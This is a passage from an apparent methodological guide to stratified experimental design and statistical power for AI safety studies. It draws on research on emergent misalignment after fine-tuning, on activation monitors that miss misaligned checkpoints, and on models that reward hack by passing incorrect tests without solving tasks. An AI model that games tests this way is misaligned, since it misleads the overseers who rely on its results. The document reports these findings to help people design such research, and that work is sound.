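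Researchers who study AI models have an easier option. They can sample each model again, keeping the groups from the first pilot and comparing them on the new rollouts. In the example, the high-risk group would drop through regression to the mean, and both groups would then average about 20%.

Randomising within unstable or even meaningless groups does not bias a trial if the team fixes the groups before assignment. The main drawback is that stratifying by them adds little precision.

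### Grouping after the intervention has acted

Grouping on behaviour that the intervention has already changed does cause bias, and collecting more data does not remove it. Suppose that half of all training runs are prone to a late failure. Prone runs show an early warning sign and fail 80% of the time, while the others show no sign and fail 5% of the time. An intervention cures half of the prone runs, which then show no sign and fail only 5% of the time. With 400 runs in each arm, the expected results are:

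| Early behaviour | Control: runs | Control: failures | Intervention: runs | Intervention: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 200 | 160 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| No sign | 200 | 10 (5%) | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| All runs | 400 | 170 (42.5%) | 400 | 95 (23.75%) |

The intervention reduces the failure rate by 18.75 points, but the difference within each row is zero. All of its benefit comes from moving 100 runs from the first row to the second, which a comparison within rows does not count. The bottom row is correct because it compares the arms as randomised.

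If the cure is incomplete, the intervention can even look harmful among runs with no sign. Suppose the cured runs fail 20% of the time instead of 5%. The overall failure rate still falls from 42.5% to 27.5%. But among runs with no sign, the failure rate is 10% in the intervention arm and 5% under control, because in the intervention arm this group also includes the cured runs, which fail more often than the others.

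Reducing the learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less, is a realistic example. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, misalignment fell by 76.5%. Any checkpoint from such a run already reflects the intervention, so a team that matched runs on their alignment halfway through training would discard any benefit that had appeared by then.

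Clinical trials face the same difficulty with events such as a patient stopping treatment or taking extra medication. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) calls these *intercurrent events* and notes that the treatment may affect whether they occur. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) conclude that simply conditioning on an observed intermediate variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that variable is essentially random given the treatment and the baseline characteristics. An early warning sign does not meet this condition if the intervention suppresses it in the worst runs.

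### Principal stratification

Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed grouping units by the pair of early behaviours they would show under the two conditions, instead of by the one that the experimenter observes. A run that would show the warning sign under control and not under the intervention belongs to the same group whichever arm it joins. *Principal strata* therefore act like characteristics fixed at baseline, as *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, and assignment remains random within them. The example has these strata:

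| Sign under control | Sign under intervention | Share of runs | True fall in failure rate | Range without further assumptions on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 0 points | −20 to 20 points |
| Yes | No | 25% | 75 points | 45 to 100 points |
| No | No | 50% | 0 points | −2.5 to 5 points |
| No | Yes | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |

A quarter of the runs improve by 75 points, which accounts for the whole overall effect of 18.75. The experimenter cannot construct this table from the data because, as Rubin stresses, no one can observe both of a unit's potential outcomes. Control runs with the warning sign include both curable and incurable runs, and intervention runs without the sign include both cured runs and runs that were never prone.

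Analysts usually begin by assuming *monotonicity*, meaning that the intervention never causes the sign in a run that would otherwise lack it. This removes the last row of the table. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the corresponding assumption about survival, that treatment never causes a death, and shows that two of the four observed groups then each contain only one type of patient. In the example, control runs without the sign must belong to the third row, and intervention runs with the sign to the first. Since 50% of control runs lack the sign and 25% of intervention runs show it, the third row makes up 50% of runs, the first row 25%, and the curable runs the remaining 25%.

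Monotonicity is only partly testable. According to *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect* (2018), data can contradict it if the sign is more common under the intervention, but a lower rate does not prove it, so analysts must justify it on substantive grounds. This can be hard for training changes. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, insecure code made the largest models less aligned than secure code did, but it made GPT-OSS-20B more aligned, by 0.97 on the ten-point scale. The reversal may be partly noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a change pushes every model in the same direction.

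Even with monotonicity, the failure rates within the mixed groups remain unknown. The 200 control runs with the sign fail 80% of the time on average, and half of them are curable. The failure rate of the curable runs could be anywhere from 60%, if all the others fail, to 100%, if 60% of the others fail. The wide ranges in the last column come from the same reasoning.

*Principal ignorability* closes the gap by assuming that, among units with the same measured characteristics, the strata mixed together in an observed group have the same average outcome. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) notes that the measured characteristics must therefore account for every such difference between strata. The assumption holds by construction in the example and recovers the 75 points exactly. In practice, the runs that an intervention can cure may well be the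 milder cases, which could violate the assumption. The *exclusion restriction* instead assumes that the effect is zero in strata where the early sign does not change. Dividing the overall effect by the curable share then gives 18.75 / 0.25 = 75 points. But this assumption rules out an intervention that prevents late failures without affecting the early sign.

Principal ignorability is untestable, so Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, calculate how far a violation could move the answer. They suppose that an unmeasured factor differs between the two mixed strata. Let *a* be the largest ratio between the strata in how common any value of the factor is, and *b* the largest ratio between the average outcomes that go with its different values. The average outcomes of the two strata can then differ by at most a factor of

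ab / (a + b − 1).

If *a* and *b* are both 2, the limit is 4/3. Applying this limit in both arms of the example narrows the range for the effect on curable runs from 45–100 points to about 63–87 points. When the limit is 1, principal ignorability holds, and as the limit grows, the range widens to the worst case.

Researchers also dispute whether such effects are worth estimating. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that they concern an unknown subset of the population, which may be small or empty, and rest on assumptions that no real experiment could falsify. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asks whether the framework is a goal in itself or only a tool. The objection matters for a developer, who can't identify the curable runs in advance and must decide whether to apply the intervention to every run.

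Some training experiments can get around Rubin's obstacle. If the intervention starts partway through training, the team can copy a checkpoint and continue training with and without the intervention, using the same data order and random seed. If the hardware reproduces the computation exactly, the team can observe what that run does under each condition and identify its principal stratum. This requires a second continuation of every run. For most teams, measuring early behaviour before the intervention begins takes less compute.

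### Early signs and late failure

Grouping models by an early checkpoint is useful only if the checkpoint predicts what the finished model will do. The evidence from fine-tuning on insecure code is discouraging. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one at which the model was not significantly less aligned than a counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven cases that ended in misalignment, this checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36 of 40, when the models had learned 93% of the task on average. A team that sorted runs at step 8 would probably have classed all seven as safe. Differences too small to be significant may still help to rank runs, however.

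Ordinary training progress was no substitute, because its correlation with the alignment score averaged 0.07. The timing of misalignment also varied between runs of the same model. Qwen3-235B became misaligned after step 24 with one seed and after step 12 with the other.

Misalignment appeared earlier in models trained on reckless medical advice, when they had learned 38.6% of the task on average. But all 12 models became misaligned, so this early sign could not distinguish which models would fail. It might still have separated severe cases from mild ones.

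Behaviour after a different kind of fine-tuning may be more informative. For ten of the 12 models, either training on insecure code and training on medical advice both made the model less truthful, or neither did. With so few models, this pattern falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072).

Nghiem and colleagues looked for a signal in the activations, which might change before behaviour does. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained a separate predictor for each to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the measured rate exceeded 6%. On three datasets not used to train them, the predictors missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

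These figures measure how well the monitor recognises a checkpoint's current state, but assigning runs to strata requires a forecast. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the measured rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so the monitor may have some predictive value, but five checkpoints are weak evidence. Once calibrated, the monitor takes far fewer resources than repeated behavioural tests, and Nghiem and colleagues recommend it mainly as a screen to help developers decide when to run those tests.

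Waiting for a later checkpoint would improve the forecast but leave less training in which the intervention could work. If most runs show no warning sign until misalignment begins, an experimenter who waits for one is testing a treatment for misalignment rather than a way to prevent it.

A calibrated monitor also may not work on new runs. The original fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A version calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. Calibration also requires examples of failure: when the researchers withheld nearly all the datasets that reliably cause misalignment, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. A team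 working with a new architecture would therefore have to train several runs past the point of failure and score them before it could sort other runs by their activations.

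## Randomising within strata

Once a team has its strata, it can randomise within them. Statisticians also call this *blocking*, and the strata *blocks*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the strata in writing, using only information from before the assignment.
2. Shuffle the units in each stratum, give the intervention to the first half and keep the rest as controls.
3. After the trial, subtract the intervention units' average harm rate from the control units' average in each stratum.
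4. Average these differences, weighting each stratum by its share of the population.

With 20 runs that mirror the three-band population, the team gives the intervention to six low-band runs, three middle-band runs and one top-band run. Given enough rollouts, the differences between arms are 0.5, 5 and 25 points, and weighting them by 60%, 30% and 10% gives the correct average of 4.3 points. The two high-risk runs always land in different arms, whereas they would land in the same arm 47% of the time if the team ignored the bands.

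In symbols, the estimate is

Σ W_k (C_k − T_k),

where W_k is the population share of stratum k, and C_k and T_k are the average harm rates of its control and intervention units. Pashley and Miratrix (2020), in *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, weight by shares of the sample, which comes to the same thing if the sample mirrors the population. For a fixed set of units, the variance is

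Σ W_k² (S²_Ck / n_Ck + S²_Tk / n_Tk − S²_Dk / n_k).

Here n_Ck and n_Tk are the numbers of units in the two arms of stratum k, and n_k is their total. S²_Ck is the variance of the harm rates that the stratum's units would show under control, S²_Tk is the same under the intervention, and S²_Dk is the variance of the individual effects. All three describe variation inside a stratum, so differences between strata add nothing to the error. Each unit joins only one arm, so no one can observe its individual effect. Analysts therefore drop the last term, which makes the variance estimate slightly too large on average.

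Estimating the other two terms requires at least two units per arm in every stratum, and the top band in the example has only one per arm. Merging it with the middle band would solve that problem, but the two high-risk runs would then end up in the same arm 43% of the time. Including at least four high-risk runs would be better, if the team can find them.

### Why badly chosen strata cause no bias

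Within a stratum, every unit has the same chance of joining the control arm. Averaged over all possible random assignments, the control units' harm rate therefore equals the rate the whole stratum would show under control. The same holds for the intervention units, so the weighted sum of the differences is also right on average. The estimate is unbiased whatever the units in a stratum have in common, even if a team groups its models by the first letter of their names.

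The argument holds only if the team fixes the strata in advance. A team that redraws them after seeing the results can choose, even unintentionally, the grouping that makes the intervention look best.

Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, distinguishes two kinds of bias. *Ex-ante* bias is the average error before anyone draws the assignment, and it is zero for every stratification that puts half of each stratum in each arm. *Ex-post* bias is the expected error given the assignment drawn. In the earlier example, when both high-risk runs fell in the control arm, the apparent effect was 11.65 points instead of 4.3, an ex-post bias of 7.35 points. Good strata rule out such assignments, but useless ones leave them about as likely as before.

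The analysis has to use the same strata as the assignment, especially when the proportion of models given the intervention differs between strata. A cautious developer might give an intervention to three of four high-risk models but only three of 12 low-risk ones. If the baseline risks are 50% and 1% and the intervention halves both, a pooled comparison shows 12.75% harm with the intervention and 5.9% without it. The intervention appears to roughly double the harm, and collecting more data would make this wrong result look more certain. A stratified analysis correctly estimates that the intervention reduces harm by 6.6 percentage points.

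If every stratum has the same share of its units in each arm, the pooled and stratified estimates are identical, but their standard errors differ. The pooled standard error still includes the differences between strata that the design has removed, so it is usually too large and can hide a real effect. Pashley and Miratrix prove that it can also be too small when the strata have similar averages and the units within each stratum vary a lot.

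### Blocks, pairs and minimisation

Strata can be as large as half the panel or as small as two units. Bai proves that the most precise design that treats half of each stratum is a *matched-pair* design. Each stratum in this design has two units, and a coin toss decides which one receives the intervention. The team sorts the units by the sum of their expected outcomes under the two conditions, as in Gui and Kim's procedure, and pairs adjacent units.

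The proof starts from the fact that any larger stratum is equivalent to a lottery over pairings. Suppose that a team puts four runs in one stratum and picks two at random for the intervention, which gives six equally likely results. It would get the same six results, with the same probabilities, by choosing at random one of the three ways to pair the runs and then tossing a coin in each pair. The stratum of four is therefore as precise as the average of the three pairings, and no better than the best of them. For any pairing, the part of the variance that the design can influence is

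(1/4n²) Σ (g_i − g_j)²,

where n is the number of pairs, g is a unit's sum of expected outcomes and the total runs over the two members i and j of each pair. Pairing neighbours makes it as small as possible.

Nobody knows g before the trial, but the pairing depends only on the order of the units, so one measurement is enough if g rises steadily with it. A pilot harm rate probably meets this condition for most interventions, since a model that is riskier under control will usually remain riskier with the intervention. In simulations based on ten published economics trials, Bai found that pairing on the baseline value of the outcome reduced the standard error by 10% on average compared with the original designs.

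The drawback of pairs is that they make the remaining uncertainty hard to measure. With one unit per arm, the data contain no information about the variance within a pair, as Pashley and Miratrix explain in *Insights on Variance Estimation for Blocked and Matched Pairs Designs* (2017). Analysts use the spread of the pair differences instead. With K pairs, differences d_k and an average difference d, the estimated variance is

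Σ (d_k − d)² / (K(K − 1)).

This formula counts real differences in effect as noise. Suppose we have ten perfectly matched pairs from the three-band population: six low, three middle and one high. Apart from rollout noise, the estimate for those 20 runs is exactly 4.3 points whichever run in each pair is assigned the intervention, yet the formula gives a standard error of 2.4. That is too large even for estimating the effect in the wider population that the runs came from, where the true standard error is about 1.6.

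Bai offers a corrected test and a simpler compromise, merging neighbouring pairs into sets of four with two units in each arm. When the simulations matched on many characteristics, sets of four had a mean squared error 27% higher than pairs, but the test's false-positive rate was about the nominal 5%, compared with 2% for pairs. When the simulations matched on the baseline outcome alone, the error was only 4% higher. A team that groups models by a pilot rate therefore loses little by using sets of four. If one training run crashes, the team can keep the others in the set, provided crashes are equally common in both arms.

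Blocks and pairs both require a complete list of units at the start. Many clinical trials recruit patients one at a time, and some use *minimisation*. When a patient arrives, software checks how similar patients are distributed between the arms and favours the arm that would leave the totals more even. It usually follows this preference with a fixed probability, such as 80%, so that staff can't predict the assignment. A developer could do the same with customer deployments that start on different dates. If the intervention arm already has three high-risk deployments and the control arm has one, the next high-risk deployment would probably go to control.

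Minimisation can balance more characteristics than stratification, because it handles each one separately and doesn't need a group for every combination. But each assignment depends on all the earlier ones, so the variance formula for strata doesn't apply. Strata or pairs are simpler for training runs that the team plans in advance.

### One model in both arms

The main difference between models and patients is that a team can copy a finished model. *Inference-time* interventions, such as a system prompt or a monitor, act on a finished model while it runs. To test one, a team can put a copy of each model in each arm, so that every model is its own perfect match, as in Cooper and Velásquez's experiment.

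For 20 models from the three-band population, with many rollouts each, the standard error of the average effect is about 1.6 points, compared with 5.1 when the team divided 20 runs between the arms. The remaining error comes from differences in how much the intervention helps each model, so the number of models still limits what the team can conclude about models it hasn't tested. Strata no longer improve the balance between arms in this design, but they still help the team weight the panel to match the population.

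The team should also interleave rollouts from the two conditions in random order, using the same scenarios in both. This spreads the effect of any change to a hosted model across both conditions, such as the update that Cooper and Velásquez suspected.

### Sites and periods

A team can't copy a live deployment as easily as a model, because the customers, staff and money are real. To test a rule that a person must approve each payment, the team can randomise whole sites within strata based on their past incident rates. Alternatively, it can use a *crossover*, in which each site operates with and without the rule in different periods, in random order. Each site then acts as its own control, much as a copied model does.

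Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) specify a crossover of this kind for companies' AI agents in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, but have not run it. It would test an engineering question: whether a system can gain new skills without changing how it responds to extra computing capacity. The design works only if each cluster returns to a comparable state between periods. They suggest saving an agent's software environment and rolling back to it could help, but do not claim this would be enough.

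The effects of a safety rule would probably persist after the rule ends. A rollback can erase an agent's files and memory, but the staff will remember the first period. If they learned to watch for improper payments under the approval rule, they may keep watching after it ends, and the control period will look safer than it should. If half of the sites start under control, the team can detect part of this problem by comparing the sites' first periods alone.

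Interaction between sites can also bias the comparison. If misaligned emails provoke more misaligned emails, as seemed to happen in the vending-machine simulations, an intervention that improves one agent might also reduce harm among the control agents it trades with, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Assigning whole markets to one arm avoids this but leaves fewer units to randomise. In each of these designs, the sample size is the number of sites, markets or periods that the team randomised.

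### Training runs and permutation tests

Copying the model helps less when the intervention changes training. Even if both arms start from the same checkpoint, their training runs diverge, so the team still needs several runs per arm.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) illustrates this with a typical experiment on reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without solving the task. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in unrelated settings, but using a prompt during training that calls hacking acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tested whether earlier training on about 56,000 synthetic documents with the same message would also prevent it. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with and without the document training, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating.

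The document training appeared to backfire. On a combined misalignment score, the four runs with it ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without it between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny computed the main error bars by resampling the evaluation results of all the runs in a condition together. They note that this can understate the variation between runs, so they also reduced each run to one score and repeated the comparison with an exact permutation test.

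A *permutation test* measures how unusual the observed difference would be if the intervention had changed nothing. Each run would then have had the same score in either arm, so the analyst can relabel the runs in every way the design allows and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the share of relabellings with a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful for harm rates because a few runs often have much higher rates than the rest.

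There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. All four runs with the document training scored higher than all five without it, so no other division gave as large a difference, and the p-value was 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest p-value possible with groups of these sizes, however large the effect. When Jose and Stastny left out one evaluation, on which the document training had raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, the p-value rose to 2/126, or 0.016.

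This is good evidence that the gap between the two groups is more than variation in the reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about the documents' effect, because the four runs appear to share a single document-trained model, and a second round of document training might have produced a different one. The comparison also covers only runs that learned to hack, and the documents made models learn this faster and more reliably. It therefore describes how misaligned the models that hacked became, which may differ from the documents' effect across all runs.

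### The price of strata

Stratification improves an experiment by ruling out bad assignments. *Randomization choices*, a guide from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which tests US government programmes, illustrates this with four buildings, two large and two small. Two buildings get advisers who help residents apply for student aid, and the true effect is 25 points. Without strata, there are six possible assignments, and the estimate can be wrong by up to 15 points. Stratifying by size removes the two worst assignments and reduces the largest error to 10 points.

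A permutation test, however, can only compare the result with assignments that could have happened. Every assignment that the strata rule out therefore raises the smallest p-value the test can reach. For ten runs, with half in each arm, the figures are:

| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No strata | 252 | 0.008 |
| Strata of 4 and 6 | 6 × 20 = 120 | 0.017 |
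| Strata of 4, 4 and 2 | 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 | 0.028 |
| Five matched pairs | 2⁵ = 32 | 0.0625 |

The smallest possible p-value is two divided by the number of possible assignments, because swapping the arms gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. With five matched pairs, the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if the intervention eliminates all harm. With six pairs the minimum is 0.031, but reaching it requires all six differences to have the same sign. If even one pair differs in the other direction, however slightly, the p-value is at least 0.0625.

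Multiple comparisons make the limit tighter. A team that tests ten interventions and divides the 5% threshold by ten needs a p-value below 0.005. Ten runs cannot produce a value that small, even without strata. Six runs per arm is enough, because the smallest possible value is then 0.002.

A t-test has no such minimum, but it makes up for missing data by assuming that the differences are roughly normal, which is doubtful in a population as skewed as the three-band one. For a given standard error, its confidence intervals also widen as strata use up *degrees of freedom*, the independent pieces of information left for estimating the variance. Ten runs without strata leave eight degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors either side of the estimate. Arranging the runs in five pairs leaves four, and the interval extends 2.78. Pairing therefore has to cut the standard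 error by about 17% to keep the interval the same width.

A low minimum p-value is of little use if the assignment is badly unbalanced. Stratifying is worth a higher minimum p-value if it prevents enough unbalanced assignments, which depends on how well the strata predict harm.

The Office of Evaluation Sciences tries to block "whenever possible", and the statistician George Box advised experimenters to block what they can and randomise the rest. Pashley and Miratrix broadly agree, but they identify several situations in which blocking reduces precision, such as when the strata are unrelated to the outcome. In their simulations, the worst case was eight blocks with identical averages, where blocking increased the variance by about 7%. The increase reached 30% when the share of treated units also varied between blocks, from 10% to 30%. In the most favourable case, blocking reduced the variance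 by 92%.

Their real example is a teacher-training trial that used geographical blocks, with between 52% and 87% of teachers treated in each. Using the teachers' actual test scores, they calculated that these blocks made the standard error 4% larger than using no blocks, while blocks of the same sizes based on an earlier test would have made it 33% smaller. Grouping models by developer could also increase the standard error, as the geographical blocks did, if developer predicts little about risk in the chosen setting.

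Another mistake is to make the strata resemble one another. A team might put one low-risk, one middle-risk and one high-risk model in every stratum so that each one represents the whole trial. This leaves the variation in baseline risk inside the strata, where it adds to the error. In a simulation of such groupings, the standard error was about 10% larger than without strata.

A team can also leave out the strata and adjust for pilot rates in the analysis. *Randomization choices* notes that this may be enough in larger trials, but that in small samples, adjusting for characteristics that turn out not to predict the outcome can increase the variance. In Bai's simulations, regression adjustment after unrestricted assignment reduced the mean squared error by only 5% on average, much less than pairing on the same characteristics did.

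If ten training runs start from one checkpoint and differ only in their seeds, the team can't measure anything in advance that distinguishes them. Strata would be arbitrary, so the team should randomise all ten together. If four runs start from one base model and six from another with a very different pilot rate, two strata are probably worthwhile, even though they raise the minimum p-value from 0.008 to 0.017. Matched pairs make sense only with more than ten runs and pilot rates precise enough to distinguish models with similar rates.

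## How much power stratification adds

A team that stratifies needs fewer runs to detect the same effect. The reduction is simplest to calculate when each run supplies a single rollout, and the later cases build on this one. Taking one rollout per run suits customer deployments that a team audits once, but it would be wasteful for training runs, which are expensive and can each supply thousands of rollouts.

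### The size of a pooled comparison

With n runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two harm rates is

√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n),

where p₀ is the rate under control and p₁ the rate under the intervention. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

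n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* has the same formula for any two groups with different variances.

In the three-band example, the rates are 8.6% and 4.3%, the sum in square brackets is 0.1198, and n is 509 runs per arm. *Statistical primer* uses a variant that sets the significance threshold from the average of the two rates, which gives 512. Weaker interventions need far larger studies because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. An intervention that removed a quarter of the harm instead of half would need about 2,360 runs per arm.

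### What proportional allocation saves

Of the 0.1198, 0.0258 comes from differences between the bands' average rates. This part disappears in a stratified study with *proportional allocation*, in which each band supplies its population share of the runs in both arms. The remaining 0.0939 comes from chance within the bands, so the required number of runs falls by 22%, to 399 per arm.

Proportional allocation still distributes runs inefficiently. The low band receives 60% of the runs but contributes only about a tenth of the remaining variance, because its outcomes are almost always harmless. The high band receives 10% of the runs but contributes nearly half of the variance, because about half of its control outcomes are harmful.

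### Sampling the risky bands more heavily

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934, minimises the variance for a fixed total number of observations. If each band divides its runs equally between the arms, the number of runs from band k should be proportional to

W_k S_k, with S_k = √(p₀ₖ(1 − p₀ₖ) + p₁ₖ(1 − p₁ₖ)),

where W_k is the band's population share. The reason for the square root is that returns diminish. Band k contributes W_k²S_k²/n_k to the variance, and *TS-Neyman* (2026), which applies the idea to model evaluation, notes that one more observation reduces this kind of term by W_k²S_k²/[n_k(n_k + 1)]. A team that always puts its next run where this reduction is largest ends up close to the Neyman proportions. The required number of runs per arm becomes 7.85 × (Σ W_k S_k)² / (p₀ − p₁)², which is 267 in the example.

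| Design | Low band | Middle band | High band | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | left to chance | left to chance | left to chance | 509 |
| Proportional allocation | 239 | 120 | 40 | 399 |
| Neyman allocation | 78 | 119 | 70 | 267 |

As *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024) explains, stratifying helps when the strata have different average outcomes, while oversampling helps when they have different variances. Strata with different harm rates usually differ in both, since the variance p(1 − p) rises with the harm rate p up to 50%.

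Neyman allocation takes 26% of its runs from the high band, which makes up 10% of the population. The estimate still weights each band's difference by its population share, so the extra runs make the high band's difference more precise without changing the quantity being estimated. Pooling the 267 runs in each arm without these weights would give harm rates of about 18% and 9%, and the apparent effect of 9 points would be twice the true one.

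The team can also divide the runs unequally between the arms. Yamin's *When and How to Pilot* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to make the number of runs in each combination of stratum and arm proportional to the stratum's share times the standard deviation in that arm. Control outcomes vary more in all three bands, so the control arm would get 57% of the runs. This would reduce the total only from 534 runs to about 523, which is hardly worth the complication.

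A more serious drawback is the difficulty of finding high-band runs. If the team learns a run's band only by training and piloting it, 70 high-band runs per arm require about 1,400 candidates in total, whereas the proportional design needs 798. Neyman allocation therefore suits cases where sorting runs into bands takes little time or money compared with measuring the outcome. For example, a team may already have pilot rates for hundreds of deployments but have to pay experts to judge each new incident.

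### Allocating from a small pilot

The standard deviations in the formula are unknown before the trial, and estimating them from a small pilot can do more harm than good. In simulations based on four field experiments, Yamin compared the variance under each rule with the variance under the ideal allocation. Sampling strata in proportion to their population shares, with equal arms, increased the variance by at most 5.59%. Neyman allocation with standard deviations from a pilot of 30 people increased it by 72% on average in the stratified design. In six of the nine simulated settings, the average increase under Neyman allocation was infinite, because a group whose pilot outcomes were all identical had an estimated variance of zero and received no observations in the main trial.

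This failure is likely when harm is rare. A pilot with 20 control runs in the low band, each producing one outcome, has an 82% chance of showing no harm. The formula would then assign no control runs to a band that makes up 60% of the population.

Yamin's alternative calculates a confidence set for the variances and chooses the allocation with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. It keeps proportional allocation until the pilot is informative. With a pilot of 500, it captured 47% of the available gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for the plug-in formula. The available gain was small in his data, but in the three-band example proportional allocation needs about 50% more runs than Neyman allocation, so cautiously shifting runs towards the risky bands would help more there.

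Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested a simpler safeguard on real models while estimating benchmark accuracy from a small number of expert labels. A smaller model answered every question ten times, and they grouped the questions into five strata by how much its answers disagreed in meaning. As the safeguard, they added 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no stratum could be sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. On the MMLU-Redux benchmark, squared error was about 91% of that of simple random sampling under proportional allocation and about 84% under the cautious Neyman allocation. The largest reduction across four benchmarks was 28%. These gains are smaller than in the three-band example, probably because strata based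 on a weaker model's uncertainty differ less than the invented bands do.

### Variance between models and between rollouts

Most safety experiments collect many rollouts from each model. If every model supplies m rollouts and each arm has k models, the variance of the pooled difference is

(B + R/m) / k.

B is the variance between models' true rates, summed over the two arms, and R is the average of p(1 − p), also summed over the arms. In the example, B is 0.0258 and R is 0.0939. More rollouts reduce only the second term.

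The table gives the standard error in percentage points with 20 models per arm. The third column uses two strata, split at a pilot threshold of 4 harmful rollouts in 20. These strata account for about 71% of the variance between models.

| Rollouts per model | Different models in each arm, no strata | Different models in each arm, pilot strata | Same 20 models in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
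| 10 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Without strata, the standard error would be 3.6 points even with unlimited rollouts. The effect is 4.3 points, so the study would detect it only about 22% of the time. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that a trial with k clusters per arm can reach its target power only if k is greater than nρ, where n is the sample size needed if observations were independent and ρ is the correlation within clusters. Here the clusters are models, n is 509 and ρ, averaged over both arms, is 0.216, so the team needs at least 110 models per arm however many rollouts it collects.

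Their example was a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 midwifery teams per arm. If the correlation within teams was 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. At a correlation of 0.07, no number of women per team would be enough, because the smallest detectable rise would be 12 points. The correlation within clusters is much higher than 0.07 for the three-band models.

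Stratification helps more when each model has more rollouts. With one rollout per model, even perfect strata reduce the number of runs needed by only 22%, because most of the noise comes from the rollouts. With 100 rollouts per model, 96% of the variance comes from differences between models, which strata can remove. With unlimited rollouts, the two imperfect pilot groups would reduce the number of models needed per arm from 110 to 33. This calculation uses a normal approximation, which is optimistic when an arm of 20 contains only about three high-risk models.

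When the same 20 finished models can run in both arms, the standard error of 1.6 points describes uncertainty about the average benefit in other models. Detecting an effect in those 20 models is much easier. With unlimited rollouts, all 20 would show an improvement, and a permutation test that swaps the two conditions within each model would give a p-value of about two in a million.

For a fixed budget, an unstratified comparison has the lowest variance with √(cR/B) rollouts per model, where c is the cost of adding a model divided by the cost of adding a rollout. In the example, that is about 190 rollouts per model if a training run costs 10,000 times as much as a rollout, and 19 if it costs 100 times as much.

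### When strata add little

Strata that explain a share r of the variance between models, B, reduce it to (1 − r)B. In the vending-machine emails, developers' names explained roughly 5% of this variance. With 20 models per arm, strata with r = 0.05 would lower the standard error only from 3.59 to 3.50 points. Even at r = 0.5, the standard error would fall by 29%.

Splitting the panel into more strata also brings diminishing returns. *Balancing Covariates in Survey Experiments* (2026) divides the effect of stratification on precision into a gain that depends on how far the strata's averages differ and a smaller loss that depends on the variation within them. Stratification improves precision as long as there are not too many strata. AI panels reach that limit early. A team with 20 models and five strata has only four models per stratum, the minimum for estimating the variance, so it cannot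 oversample the risky strata.

Stratification adds the least precision to the estimate of the average effect when harm is rare in every stratum. Suppose half of a set of test prompts elicit harm 0.5% of the time and the other half 1.5%. One group is three times as risky, but each group's rate is only half a percentage point from the mean. The between-group variance is the square of that distance, which is tiny compared with the chance variation in individual outcomes. With one outcome per prompt, detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 4,670 prompts per arm without strata, 4,660 with proportional allocation and 4,350 with Neyman allocation.

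### Power in published safety tests

The figure of 4,670 also appears in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which audits eight widely used suites of safety prompts. The power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for the 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench (520 prompts) had 22.6%. These values match a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction and needs 3,679 prompts per arm for 80% power. With a two-sided test, the range would be about 9% to 47%.

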